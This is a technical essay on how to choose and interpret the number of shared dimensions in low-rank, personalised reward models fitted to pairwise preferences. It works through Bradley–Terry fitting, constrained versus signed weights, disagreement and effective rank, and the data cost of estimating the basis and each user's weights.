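# Choosing the number of dimensions in low-rank reward models fitted to pairwise preferences

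## Reward models built from shared dimensions

A low-rank reward model is a statistical model of what many different people prefer. It has a small number of scoring functions that everyone shares and a set of weights for each person. A person's reward for a response is the weighted sum of that response's scores. Much of the recent work on these models concerns large language models, whose developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This stage trains a language model to produce responses that score higher on a function used as a proxy for human approval. Usually, one function is used for everyone. A low-rank model lets people differ without a wholly separate function for each of them, and its builder must choose the number of shared functions, K.

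### Comparisons and the pooled reward

Each comparison used to fit the model records which of two responses to the same prompt a given user preferred, but not how strongly. Researchers collect comparisons because, as Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) note in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, people usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each a precise score.

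Turning wins into scores takes an assumption about how choices arise, and most work in this area uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model each response has a reward r, and the probability that a user prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

the logistic function of the difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, remove that slack by requiring each user's scores to sum to zero.

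In standard RLHF, the reward does not depend on the user. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 always choose A and the other 30 always choose B. The best-fitting pooled model gives A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 0.7 probability of choosing A. It would fit the same difference if all 100 people were unsure and each chose A seven times in ten. The model therefore cannot distinguish disagreement between people from hesitation within one person, and more comparisons only make its estimate of the difference more precise. A language model that maximises this reward gives A to everybody, including the 30 who always choose B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this kind of pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Freedman (2026) reports the proof in *Adaptive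 Pluralistic Alignment* and warns that the rule can systematically give minority preferences too little weight.

The opposite extreme is a separate reward model for each person. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on one user's answers alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, which is more than most people will answer.

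### The reward matrix and its factors

The rewards of many users form a matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each response. Most of the matrix is blank in practice because each user judges only a few pairs. One user's comparisons can help predict another's only if their rows are related. In *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) assume that the rows are related because people's choices depend on a handful of factors, such as quality, price and aesthetics. The factors don't have to be identified beforehand.

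In matrix terms, the assumption is that the reward matrix has rank K or comes close to it. An N × K table of weights, where N is the number of users, multiplied by a table of scores with K rows, then reproduces the whole matrix. For user u, prompt x and response y,

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

The K functions in φ are the reward basis, and the K numbers in w_u are the user weights. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is the special case where all users have the same weights.

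An invented example has three users, two basis functions (K = 2) and four responses to a prompt about how to fix a dripping tap. The first basis function scores technical detail and the second scores friendliness. The top two rows of the table show the basis function scores, and the bottom three show each user's resulting rewards.

| | y1: extract from a manual | y2: chatty tip | y3: friendly walkthrough | y4: one bare line |
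|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_1, detail | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| φ_2, friendliness | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, w = (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, w = (0.2, 0.8) | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe, w = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Ben's reward for the chatty tip is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, and his reward for the manual is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4. The difference is 1.8, so the model predicts that he prefers the tip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86. The model can predict this even if Ben never compared these two responses, as long as his other comparisons were enough to estimate his weights. The probability is 0.05 for Ana and exactly 0.5 for Chloe. A pooled model fitted to this pair alone, with equally many comparisons from each person, would predict 0.47 for all three, which is about right for Chloe but badly wrong for Ana and Ben.

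At this size the factorisation saves nothing, because it uses 14 numbers (six weights and eight scores) to represent twelve rewards. But with 1,000 users and 10,000 responses, the full matrix has ten million entries, while a factorisation with K = 5 has only 55,000 numbers.

Shenfeld and colleagues use a second matrix, which suits the data better. It has a row for each of the N users and a column for each of the M response pairs, and each entry is the difference between a user's rewards for the two responses, such as Ben's 1.8. Its rank is also at most K, because the difference between two mixtures of K functions is also a mixture of K functions. The researcher observes only a 1 or a 0 in each cell where a user made a choice.

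"Detail" and "friendliness" are labels invented for the example, and they cannot be learned from comparisons alone. Comparisons also do not determine a unique basis. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that transforming the basis by any invertible K × K matrix, and the weights by its inverse, leaves every reward unchanged. For example, the sum and difference of the two functions above could replace them, with Ben's weights changed to 0.5 and −0.3.

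### Computing the basis from an embedding

A shop or a film service can store the basis as a table, with K scores for every item in its catalogue. For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many of these to put in a table. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that the number of possible items grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length. Even at the low end of the ranges they give, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and texts of 2,048 tokens, the count has more than 9,000 digits. A table would also have no entry for a response that nobody had compared yet, and a reward model has to score such responses all the time once training starts.

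The way out is to compute φ from an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network produces for a text just before its final output. Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model whose embedding e(x, y) has D = 4,096 numbers, leave that network as it is, and fit only a K × D matrix A:

φ(x, y) = A e(x, y).

The model then has 4,096K fitted numbers for the basis and NK for the users, or 25,480 in total when K = 5 and N = 1,000. Any text with an embedding now has K scores, but A can only recombine what the embedding already contains. If two responses differ in humour and the embedding barely encodes humour, no choice of K will separate them. Bose and colleagues mention two more flexible versions, one that replaces A with a small neural network and one that also trains the reward model's earlier layers.

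### Two stages of fitting

Seen users are those whose comparisons help fit the basis. The first stage estimates φ and the weights of all seen users together by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of their comparisons. LoRe averages each user's contribution over that user's comparisons, so a user with a thousand comparisons counts no more than one with ten.

In this stage, the unknown weights multiply the unknown basis, so the objective is not convex. It has many local optima, and the result can depend on where the search begins. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from the matrix of recorded choices, treating its ones and zeros as a noisy version of the underlying probabilities. They use singular value decomposition to extract the matrix's K strongest patterns, and train the network for φ to match the part that corresponds to the response pairs. They then refine the basis and weights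 together by maximizing likelihood, with a penalty on large user weights. In their tests over ten random seeds, starting from random values instead made performance much more variable, especially for new users.

The second stage deals with unseen users. With φ fixed, only the K numbers in w_u are unknown, so the problem is an ordinary logistic regression, and a few comparisons can be enough. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues gave each new user between about 4 and 50, depending on the dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question based on the answers so far, aiming for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. They report that 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random. For users who have answered nothing, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, suggest starting from the average weights of the seen users.

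The saving depends on whether the K functions fitted to earlier users can be combined to express the new user's preferences. Stage two can find only the mixtures of those functions that the weights allow. If a taste played no part in fitting the basis, there may be no weights that express it, however many questions the person answers.

### From collaborative ranking to language models

Before it was applied to language models, the factorisation was used in collaborative ranking, which uses comparisons from many users to predict how each user would order a catalogue. Lu and Negahban fit a user-by-item score matrix under the Bradley–Terry model. They push the estimate towards low rank by penalising the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent patterns. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Neeman and colleagues (2015) fit a score matrix of rank K to the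 same kind of data. They prove that the number of comparisons needed from each user grows in proportion to K and only slowly with the size of the catalogue.

PAL applies the idea to embeddings in two forms. In PAL-A, each user has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of K prototype points, and a response gets a higher reward the closer it is to that point in a learned space. In PAL-B, each user has a weighted average of K prototype functions of the prompt, and the reward is the inner product of that average with a representation of the response. Bose and colleagues observe that PAL-B is a special case of w_u · φ(x, y). PAL-A generally is not, because its reward depends nonlinearly on the user's weights.

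LoRe uses the form w_u · φ(x, y) directly, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has the same form but allows weights of either sign, and it trains a neural network to produce φ. Requiring non-negative weights can require a larger K. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, a single function for length is enough when weights can be negative, but non-negative weights need one function that rises with length and another that falls. Freedman drops LoRe's restriction so that some users can give negative weight to what others favour.

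LoCo-RLHF, by Lee and colleagues, computes each user's weights from known facts about the person, such as age and education, instead of fitting them freely. The reward is c_uᵀ Θ e(x, y), where c_u is the vector of those facts, Θ is a matrix of rank K, and e(x, y) is the embedding. Splitting Θ into two factors gives K weights computed from c_u and K basis functions computed from the embedding. The model can therefore predict rewards for a new user without any comparisons from them, but it predicts identical rewards for two people with identical entries in c_u.

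Two other numbers in these systems are easy to confuse with K. One is D, the width of the embedding that represents each text, which is set by the pretrained network (Lee and colleagues cite 12,288 for GPT-3). K instead describes how people's rewards for those texts vary. When φ is a linear function of the embedding, K can be at most D, because no more than D such functions can be linearly independent. The other number is the rank of a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains a low-rank correction to them. The adapter's rank limits how much the network can change, but the change is the same for every user, so a pooled reward model with an adapter of rank 64 still has one reward function for everybody. The version of LoRe that fine-tunes earlier layers has both an adapter rank and a K, and either can change without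 the other.

### The preference data

Most of the evidence on K comes from five datasets. They differ in whether people or programs made the choices, and in overlap, the extent to which different users judged the same response pairs.

- PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The way its organisers collected it prevents overlap between users and prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues work with an augmented version in which GPT-4o plays the participants from their written profiles, with 50 simulated users for each response pair. A result "on PRISM" can therefore concern real choices or simulated ones.
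- Community Alignment is a collection of human comparisons of language-model responses, with annotators in several countries.
- PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models score every response. In the experiments of Bose and colleagues each user is a random weighting of those ten scores, so the true number of dimensions is at most ten.
- Reddit TL;DR consists of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with the identity of the worker who chose between them. Bose and colleagues keep the 40 workers with at least 50 annotations, who average about 4,000 labelled pairs each. Chen and colleagues use a variant that takes its labels from summary length, with a majority of users who prefer longer summaries and a minority who prefer shorter ones.
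- Attributes is the simulated dataset that Shenfeld and colleagues built for PReF. A language model plays 84 users, each with two traits from a list of seven opposed pairs such as verbose and concise, and every user judges the same 100 response pairs.

PAL, LoRe, PReF and LoCo-RLHF all need a value of K before fitting. If K is too small, people with different tastes have to share a reward that suits neither. If it is too large, a new user's few comparisons are not enough to estimate all the weights. Chen and colleagues used two prototypes on their length-labelled summaries, where they knew there were two groups. Bose and colleagues picked K by validation from values between 2 and 50, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest choosing it from the singular values of the preference matrix. With real people, nobody knows the number of groups or factors in advance, which makes K hard to set.

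## What "number of dimensions" means

Two researchers can describe the same population perfectly and still report different numbers of dimensions. The number depends on whether weights can be negative, whether preferences everyone shares count as a dimension, and how much a weak pattern counts relative to a strong one. PAL, LoRe and PReF make different choices on these points, so K = 5 in one of them isn't the same quantity as K = 5 in another.

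### Signed and constrained weights

The most permissive definition is the smallest K for which w_u · φ(x, y) reproduces every user's rewards when the weights can be any real numbers. This signed count equals the rank of the matrix of reward differences. We use differences because a function that gives every response to a prompt the same score, such as a score for the prompt's topic, would add a dimension to the rewards without changing any choices.

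In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. The same kind of factorisation is used for satellite images in which each pixel mixes several materials. Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, describe the requirement geometrically: each user's reward is a point, and all the points must lie inside the shape whose corners are the basis functions. Users whose points lie along a line need two basis functions, which form the ends of a segment, and users spread over a plane need three, which form a triangle. In general, users who differ from one another in m independent directions need m + 1 basis functions. That number is enough for any finite group, because a shape with m + 1 corners can always be made large enough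 to contain all the points.

The constrained count is therefore one more than the number of independent ways in which users differ from one another. The signed count is the number of independent ways in which they differ from the zero reward, the reward of someone indifferent between all responses. If the zero reward lies on the line or plane through the users' points, the constrained count is one higher than the signed count, and otherwise the two are equal.

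Suppose one camp has the reward v and the other has −v. With signed weights, the model needs only one function, because the camps can give v the weights 1 and −1, but with constrained weights it needs two, v and −v.

Now suppose that everyone shares v but responds to it with different strength, so that three users have the rewards 0.5v, v and 1.5v. The signed count is still 1 and the constrained count is still 2. The basis could be 0.5v and 1.5v, with the middle user giving half the weight to each. With one constrained function, every user's weight has to be 1, so the model is the pooled reward. The step from K = 1 to K = 2 in LoRe can thus mean that people want opposite things, or only that some choose more decisively than others.

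### Consensus and disagreement

Neither count isolates disagreement. A population in which everybody has exactly the same reward has one dimension, and so does a population split into two opposed camps, if weights can be negative. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, separate what people share from what they dispute. They work with a matrix S that has a row for each judge (a person, or a language model used as an evaluator) and a column for each response. Judge k prefers response i to response j with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry model, with S_ki and S_kj as the rewards, and each row sums to zero. They write

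S = γμᵀ + UVᵀ.

The consensus μ is the average of the rows. Judge k's sensitivity, γ_k, is how strongly that judge's scores follow the consensus, and the sensitivities average to one. The product UVᵀ is the remainder. Its rank r is the disagreement rank, which Yu and colleagues select from the data and which can be zero.

The parts can be computed from a known S. The average of its rows is μ, and γ_k = (S_k · μ) / ‖μ‖², where S_k is judge k's row. Subtracting γ_k μ from each S_k leaves remainders that have no component along μ and average to zero over the judges.

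The worked example has three answers to a coding task. A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert and two general-purpose evaluators score the answers, and the two general-purpose evaluators give identical scores.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each general-purpose judge | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus μ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
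| Remainder, expert | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remainder, each general-purpose judge | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three judges have a sensitivity of 1, so subtracting the consensus from each row gives that judge's remainder. The general-purpose judges' remainder is −0.5 times the expert's, so a single pattern describes all of the disagreement and the disagreement rank is 1. The signed count is 2 because the two distinct rows of scores are not multiples of each other. The constrained count is also 2, with those two rows as the basis.

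A pooled model gives A a 0.306 probability of beating B, so it misses the expert's opposite ranking. A model with sensitivities but no UVᵀ can't represent the reversal either. The consensus ranks the buggy answer first because it averages over this particular panel, in which two of the three members missed the bug.

When the consensus is not zero, removing it lowers the signed count by exactly one, because the average of the rows is a mixture of the rows. If users share v and differ only in strength, removing the consensus leaves nothing, so the disagreement rank is zero.

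In the two-camp example, if 70% of people have the reward v and 30% have −v, the consensus is 0.4v. Sensitivities of 2.5 for the majority and −2.5 for the minority reproduce every row exactly, so the disagreement rank is zero even though the camps want opposite things. With a 51–49 split, the consensus shrinks to 0.02v and the sensitivities grow to 50 and −50. At 50–50, the consensus is zero, so γ is undefined. Yu and colleagues treat this case as pure heterogeneity, and the disagreement rank jumps to 1.

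| Population | Signed count | Constrained count | Disagreement rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, v and −v, split 70–30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two camps, v and −v, split 50–50 | 1 | 2 | 1 (no consensus) |
| Shared v, different strengths | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Coding example | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A disagreement rank of zero therefore means that people differ only in γ, not that they agree, so readers also need to check the signs of γ. Yu and colleagues regard a negative sensitivity as unlikely and suggest that such a judge may be malicious. That is reasonable for a panel of evaluators scoring the same work, but in a population of users, a negative value may just reflect a minority taste.

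The numbers of judges and responses also limit the disagreement rank, which can't exceed the number of judges minus one or the number of responses minus two. The coding example had three responses, so its disagreement rank couldn't have been more than 1, however many judges took part.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (RBD; Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) removes what people share in a simpler way. It writes each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to the population and δ_u is specific to the user. RBD allows weights of either sign. Because it only subtracts w̄, differences in strength stay in δ_u. The users with 0.5v, v and 1.5v therefore have one dimension of deviation under this split and none under Yu and colleagues' decomposition.

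### Ideal points

PAL-A describes a user by an ideal point instead of a set of weights, and this changes the count again. Let z(y) be the position of a response in a learned space with d dimensions, and let a_u be the user's ideal point in that space. Taking the reward to be minus the squared distance between them,

−‖z(y) − a_u‖² = −‖z(y)‖² + 2a_u · z(y) − ‖a_u‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The middle term is a linear reward, with the d coordinates of z(y) as its basis functions and 2a_u as the user's weights. The first term depends on the response but not on the user. An ideal point in d dimensions is therefore equivalent to d linear dimensions plus one shared term whose weight is 1 for every user.

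If each person has a favourite answer length, for example, one number is enough to describe them, but a linear model needs two functions, length and length squared. More generally, if users' ideal points spread over all d dimensions and the d + 1 functions are independent, the signed count is d + 1 and the disagreement rank is d. The constrained count is also d + 1, because every user's reward includes the shared term, so no mixture of users with weights summing to one gives the zero reward.

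In PAL, K is the number of prototype points. Chen and colleagues use this expansion in their theoretical analysis, where the map from embeddings to the learned space is linear. With a linear map, PAL-A reduces to LoRe's form, with K basis functions that each score a response by its closeness to one prototype. Their practical models use a neural network for the map. Mixtures of two prototypes lie on a straight line in the original space, but the network can bend that line into a curve that extends into all d dimensions, so a PAL model with K = 2 can need as many as d + 1 linear dimensions.

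### What stays fixed when the basis changes

A value of K says how many functions the basis contains, and it is tempting to go on and ask what each of them measures. With signed weights the question has no answer, because of the freedom to transform the basis that Shenfeld and colleagues noted. Eldagla and colleagues write the reward as e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u, where V is a D × K matrix with a column for each basis function (the transpose of A in LoRe, and unrelated to the V in UVᵀ). Take any invertible K × K matrix R, and replace V with VR and each w_u with R⁻¹w_u. The new reward is

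e(x, y)ᵀ (VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (RR⁻¹) w_u = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Every predicted probability therefore stays the same, as does the likelihood of any dataset, so no amount of data can distinguish V from VR. The penalties in RBD can't distinguish them either, because they depend only on the products Vw̄ and Vδ_u, which also stay the same.

The columns can change almost without limit. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can give a column any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any predictions. Calling the third basis function "humour" therefore describes one arbitrary choice of R.

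The span of the columns, however, doesn't change. Each column of VR is a mixture of the columns of V, and R⁻¹ turns the new columns back into the old ones, so both matrices can express the same reward functions. Each user's reward direction, Vw_u, also stays the same. When Eldagla and colleagues need axes to interpret, they take the strongest patterns in the users' deviations from the average and then apply varimax, a standard rotation that tries to make each axis depend on only a few large entries. The resulting axes depend on how users differ rather than on which basis the fit returned.

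LoRe's constraint doesn't fix the basis on its own, although Eldagla and colleagues suggest that it would when they say that dropping it loses identifiability. Abdolali and colleagues note that a constrained factorisation is never unique without further conditions, because a larger shape around the same points works just as well. For the two camps, the basis could be v and −v, with each camp putting all its weight on one function, or it could be 2v and −2v, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for one camp and the reverse for the other.

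Separability is one condition that fixes the basis. It requires that, for every basis function, at least one user's reward is exactly that function. PersonalLLM comes close to this in the setting that Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", where each simulated user aligns closely with one of the ten reward models. Another approach is to choose the smallest shape that contains all the users. This works if the users are sufficiently scattered, which among other things requires at least K − 1 users to give each basis function zero weight. The published LoRe objective contains only the likelihood and the constraint on the weights. It doesn't penalize large shapes, so its basis functions can be more extreme than any real user's taste.

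Yu and colleagues obtain an answer differently, and theirs is unique except for the sign of each pattern. They require the columns of V in UVᵀ to be orthogonal to each other and to the consensus, and the columns of U to be orthogonal and to differ in strength. These requirements select one of many equivalent descriptions, so they do not show that people's tastes are naturally organised along those axes.

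### Effective rank

A pattern that accounts for a thousandth of the differences between people adds as much to all of these counts as one that accounts for half. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, define a continuous alternative. They divide each singular value σ_k of a matrix by the sum of all of them to get a share p_k, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

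The result is between 1 and the ordinary rank. It is 1 when only one singular value is non-zero, and it equals the rank only when all non-zero singular values are equal. Singular values of 10 and 1 give 1.36. The score matrix in the coding example has singular values of about 2.45 and 1.5, so its effective rank is 1.94.

Correlation lowers the effective rank even when the ordinary rank doesn't change. Roy and Vetterli give the example of a 4 × 4 correlation matrix in which neighbouring variables have a correlation of ρ and opposite ones ρ². Both measures are 4 at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.9 the effective rank is about 1.5 while the ordinary rank is still 4.

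In a fitted model, many small singular values can together raise the effective rank substantially. One real pattern with singular value 10 and twenty noise patterns with singular value 0.5 give an effective rank of about 8.9. The effective rank also has to be computed from the users' rewards, not from the basis matrix V. If V has singular values of 1 and 1, choosing an R that stretches one column tenfold changes them to 10 and 1, which lowers the effective rank of V from 2 to 1.36 without changing any prediction.

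Eldagla and colleagues use effective rank to check whether concepts with different names are actually different. For each concept, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed only in that concept, and took the difference between the average embeddings of the two sides as the concept's direction. Their first set of eleven concepts, which included helpfulness, factuality, safety and creativity, had an effective rank of only 3.48. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. They then dropped the quality concepts except for diversity and added six style concepts, which resulted in a set of twelve with an effective rank of 5.19.

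These figures describe how one reward model's embedding arranges concepts, not how people's preferences vary. They also depend on which language model wrote the text. When two language models wrote pairs for the same six concepts from identical prompts, the two directions for each concept had an average cosine of 0.67, and the cosine for repetition was −0.25. A list of eleven values that a reward model is supposed to balance may still correspond to three or four distinguishable directions in its embedding.

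### Dimensions that improve prediction

In practice, K often means the smallest number of functions beyond which predictions of held-out comparisons stop improving. Unlike the exact counts, this number depends on the measure of predictive performance. For example, when two responses differ by 2 on v, the users with rewards 0.5v and 1.5v choose the better one with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95. A pooled model predicts the same winner for both users, so modelling the strengths of their preferences separately can't raise held-out accuracy, but it can raise held-out likelihood.

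Eldagla and colleagues tested signed and constrained weights on a synthetic population. They used ten of their twelve concepts as axes and created 60 personas, each with a few concepts it likes and a few it dislikes. All the personas judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, with 20 responses to each of 60 prompts. If each persona had judged only responses written for it, a single function that detected the intended reader could have predicted the choices without any personalisation. The final data had 14,400 comparisons, and in 37% of the distinct response pairs one persona preferred A while another preferred B. The test set contained only prompts that were entirely absent from training.

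With one function, LoRe's constrained weights gave a held-out accuracy of 0.5088, which is about chance, while RBD's signed weights gave 0.8897. At K = 2, LoRe reached 0.8881. The remaining gap of 0.0016 is about as large as the variation between random seeds, with standard deviations over three seeds of 0.0024 for RBD and 0.0015 for LoRe. The two-camp example predicts this match, because mixtures of v and −v give signed multiples of v. (When the weights also sum to one, the multiples can't be longer than v, but the fit can lengthen v to compensate.) RBD and LoRe also differ in how they regularise the fit, but the jump from chance to 0.89 would be hard to explain without the difference in weights.

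Accuracy levelled off by K = 4 (the tested values were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8). The same population therefore has ten planted axes, built from concepts with an effective rank of about five, and at most four dimensions that help predict choices. Most of the accuracy came from one signed function. Directions fitted separately to each persona scored 0.91 on a single split, only slightly more than RBD with K = 1.

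High accuracy also didn't require finding the right direction for each persona. In further runs that varied how far apart the personas were, RBD's fitted direction for roughly half of the users was closer to another persona's planted direction than to the correct one. The control shows that the method can detect planted differences, but not whether real users have such differences.

The number of dimensions at which prediction stops improving also depends on which comparisons are used and how many there are. Eldagla and colleagues kept only pairs for which the persona's preference exceeded a set margin, so that noise would not decide the label. This probably lowers the number of dimensions that appear useful, because it removes the close calls, where a weak dimension is most likely to change the winner. In simulations with a known number of prototypes, Chen and colleagues found that the number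 could be identified more reliably from PAL's accuracy as each seen user provided more comparisons.

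## What extra dimensions add and what they cost in data

A model with more functions can represent more of the ways people differ, but all the functions have to be estimated from the same comparisons. Beyond some number of functions K, estimating another one adds more error than leaving it out, even when the pattern it describes is real.

### The error from stopping at K

Suppose that a researcher already knew every user's rewards and only had to summarise them with K functions. A theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936 gives the best possible result. If the reward matrix has singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, the smallest sum of squared errors that any matrix of rank K can achieve is

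σ²_(K+1) + σ²_(K+2) + …,

and the matrix built from the K strongest patterns achieves it. Each extra function removes the next term of this sum. The terms never increase, so each function removes no more error than the one before.

In the coding example, the score matrix for three judges and three answers has squared singular values of 6 and 2.25. With K = 1, the best approximation gives all three judges the consensus scores of 0, 1 and −1. Its squared error is 2.25, or 27% of the total of 8.25. That 27% contains every disagreement between the expert and the other judges, including whether the correct answer is better than the buggy one.

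A fitted model can't beat this limit and usually won't reach it, because the embedding and any constraints on the weights restrict the model further, and it is fitted to a small sample of noisy choices.

### Getting the favourites right with two functions

A large error in rewards doesn't always mean a large error in choices. Suppose each of ten users gives a reward of 1 to a different one of ten items and 0 to the other nine. The reward matrix has rank 10. Subtracting each user's average reward changes no choices and lowers the rank to 9, and the nine nonzero singular values are all equal. A model with K = 2 therefore leaves out at least seven ninths (78%) of the sum of the squared singular values.

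Two functions are nevertheless enough to give every user the right favourite. Place the N users evenly around a circle, and put each user's favourite item at the same point as the user. User u's weights and the scores of that user's favourite are then both

(cos(2πu/N), sin(2πu/N)).

The reward is the cosine of the angle between the user and the item, which is 1 for the user's favourite and lower for every other item. Multiplying these rewards by 2/N gives one of the best rank-2 approximations to the matrix in the Eckart–Young sense.

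The singular values are equal, so this is only one of many approximations with the lowest squared error. Another gives three users the right favourites and gives the other seven a reward of zero for every item. The squared error therefore doesn't determine how many users get the right favourite.

On the circle, each user's favourite still ranks first, but its lead shrinks as N grows. It leads the items next to it by 1 − cos(2π/N), which is about 20/N² when N is large. The lead is 0.19 for ten users and 0.002 for 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user chooses the favourite over an adjacent item with probability 0.55 for ten users and 0.5005 for 100, compared with 0.73 in the original matrix.

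Multiplying all the rewards by 5.2 would restore a lead of 1 for ten users, and 100 users would need a factor of about 500. This would also magnify predicted preferences that the users don't have. In the original matrix, each user is indifferent between the nine items other than their favourite. After the rewards are multiplied by 5.2, the model gives a probability above 0.999 that the user prefers an item next to their favourite to the one on the opposite side of the circle. Two functions can therefore be enough to pick each user's best item but still predict other comparisons very badly.

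More dimensions make room for larger margins. If users and their favourites are all at distance 1 from the centre, a margin of at least 0.5 requires neighbouring points to be at least 60 degrees apart. A circle has room for six such points, a sphere in three dimensions for 12, and its four-dimensional equivalent for 24.

### The cost of the basis

A linear basis has KD fitted numbers and the users have KN weights. K² of these are redundant because of the freedom to transform the basis. The number of free parameters is therefore

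K(D + N − K).

In their PRISM experiment, Bose and colleagues used an embedding with D = 4,096 and 643 seen users, who provided an average of 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,470 in total.

| K | Free parameters | Parameters per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,738 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 9,474 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 23,670 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 234,450 | 95 |

LoRe's requirement that weights sum to one lowers these counts slightly, to 4,096 at K = 1 and 23,032 at K = 5. Even the pooled model still has more parameters than there are comparisons. If no training pair's embedding difference is a linear combination of the others, a single reward function can reproduce all 2,470 choices, even if they were random. A good fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that K is large enough or that the model has learned anything.

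Bose and colleagues fitted a single linear function with 4,096 free parameters to the pooled training comparisons from all users. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from the pretrained reward model's 58.8% to 64.0% for seen users, and from 57.3% to 61.0% for unseen users, who had contributed no training comparisons.

One likely reason is that the embedding's 4,096 directions don't matter equally. If texts barely differ along a direction, an error in its coefficient hardly changes any prediction. For example, the eleven concepts that Eldagla and colleagues first examined amounted to three or four distinct directions. A model may therefore need to estimate far fewer coefficients accurately than its parameter count suggests.

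The fitting procedure also limits which solutions the model can reach. When plain gradient descent starts from zero, every function it produces is a weighted sum of the embedding differences in the training pairs. With 2,470 pairs, it never moves in at least 1,600 of the 4,096 directions. If it stops early, it fits mostly the strongest patterns. A penalty on large coefficients has a similar effect. LoRe uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps for each parameter, so the argument about plain gradient descent applies to it only loosely.

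Sharing the basis also makes 3.84 comparisons per person usable, because every user's choices help to estimate the same K functions. Adding seen users reduces the number of comparisons each person must supply to estimate the basis, but not the number needed to estimate that person's own weights.

Parameter counts are even less informative when a neural network computes the basis. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network with about half a billion parameters on simulated choices for PRISM. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that the model predicts a higher chance of the first response being chosen for a comparison in which the user chose it than for one in which the user chose the second. AUC was consistently higher with more training data and with larger networks, and the gap between network sizes narrowed as the data grew. The amount of shared data thus affected the quality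 of the basis, but the number of parameters did not set a simple limit.

### The cost of a new user's weights

Once the basis is fixed, a new user's n comparisons only have to determine K weights. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood. Let φ_s be the difference between the basis scores of the two responses in comparison s, and let p_s be the predicted probability that the user prefers the first one. Without a penalty on the weights, the curvature matrix is

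H = Σ p_s(1 − p_s) φ_s φ_sᵀ,

where the sum runs over the user's comparisons. The inverse of H approximates the covariance of the errors in the weights. For a new pair with score difference φ, the variance of the predicted log-odds (the difference in reward) is about φᵀH⁻¹φ.

If the choices are close to even, each p_s(1 − p_s) is about 1/4, so H is about n/4 times the average of φφᵀ. Averaging φᵀH⁻¹φ over similar pairs multiplies this average matrix by its own inverse, which leaves one unit for each dimension. The average prediction variance is therefore roughly

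4K/n.

The result doesn't depend on which of the equivalent bases the model uses. With K = 5 and n = 10, the variance is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4. If the user is undecided between two responses, an error of one standard deviation moves the predicted probability from 0.5 to about 0.2 or 0.8.

More decisive choices give less information about the size of a reward difference. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and the variance is about 11K/n. But the larger error is less likely to change the predicted winner, because the true log-odds are further from zero.

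The circle becomes impractical for large populations. By the same formula, with 100 users, each user's favourite leads its neighbours by 0.002. Although each user has only two weights, estimating them with a standard deviation that small would take about two million near-even comparisons from that user.

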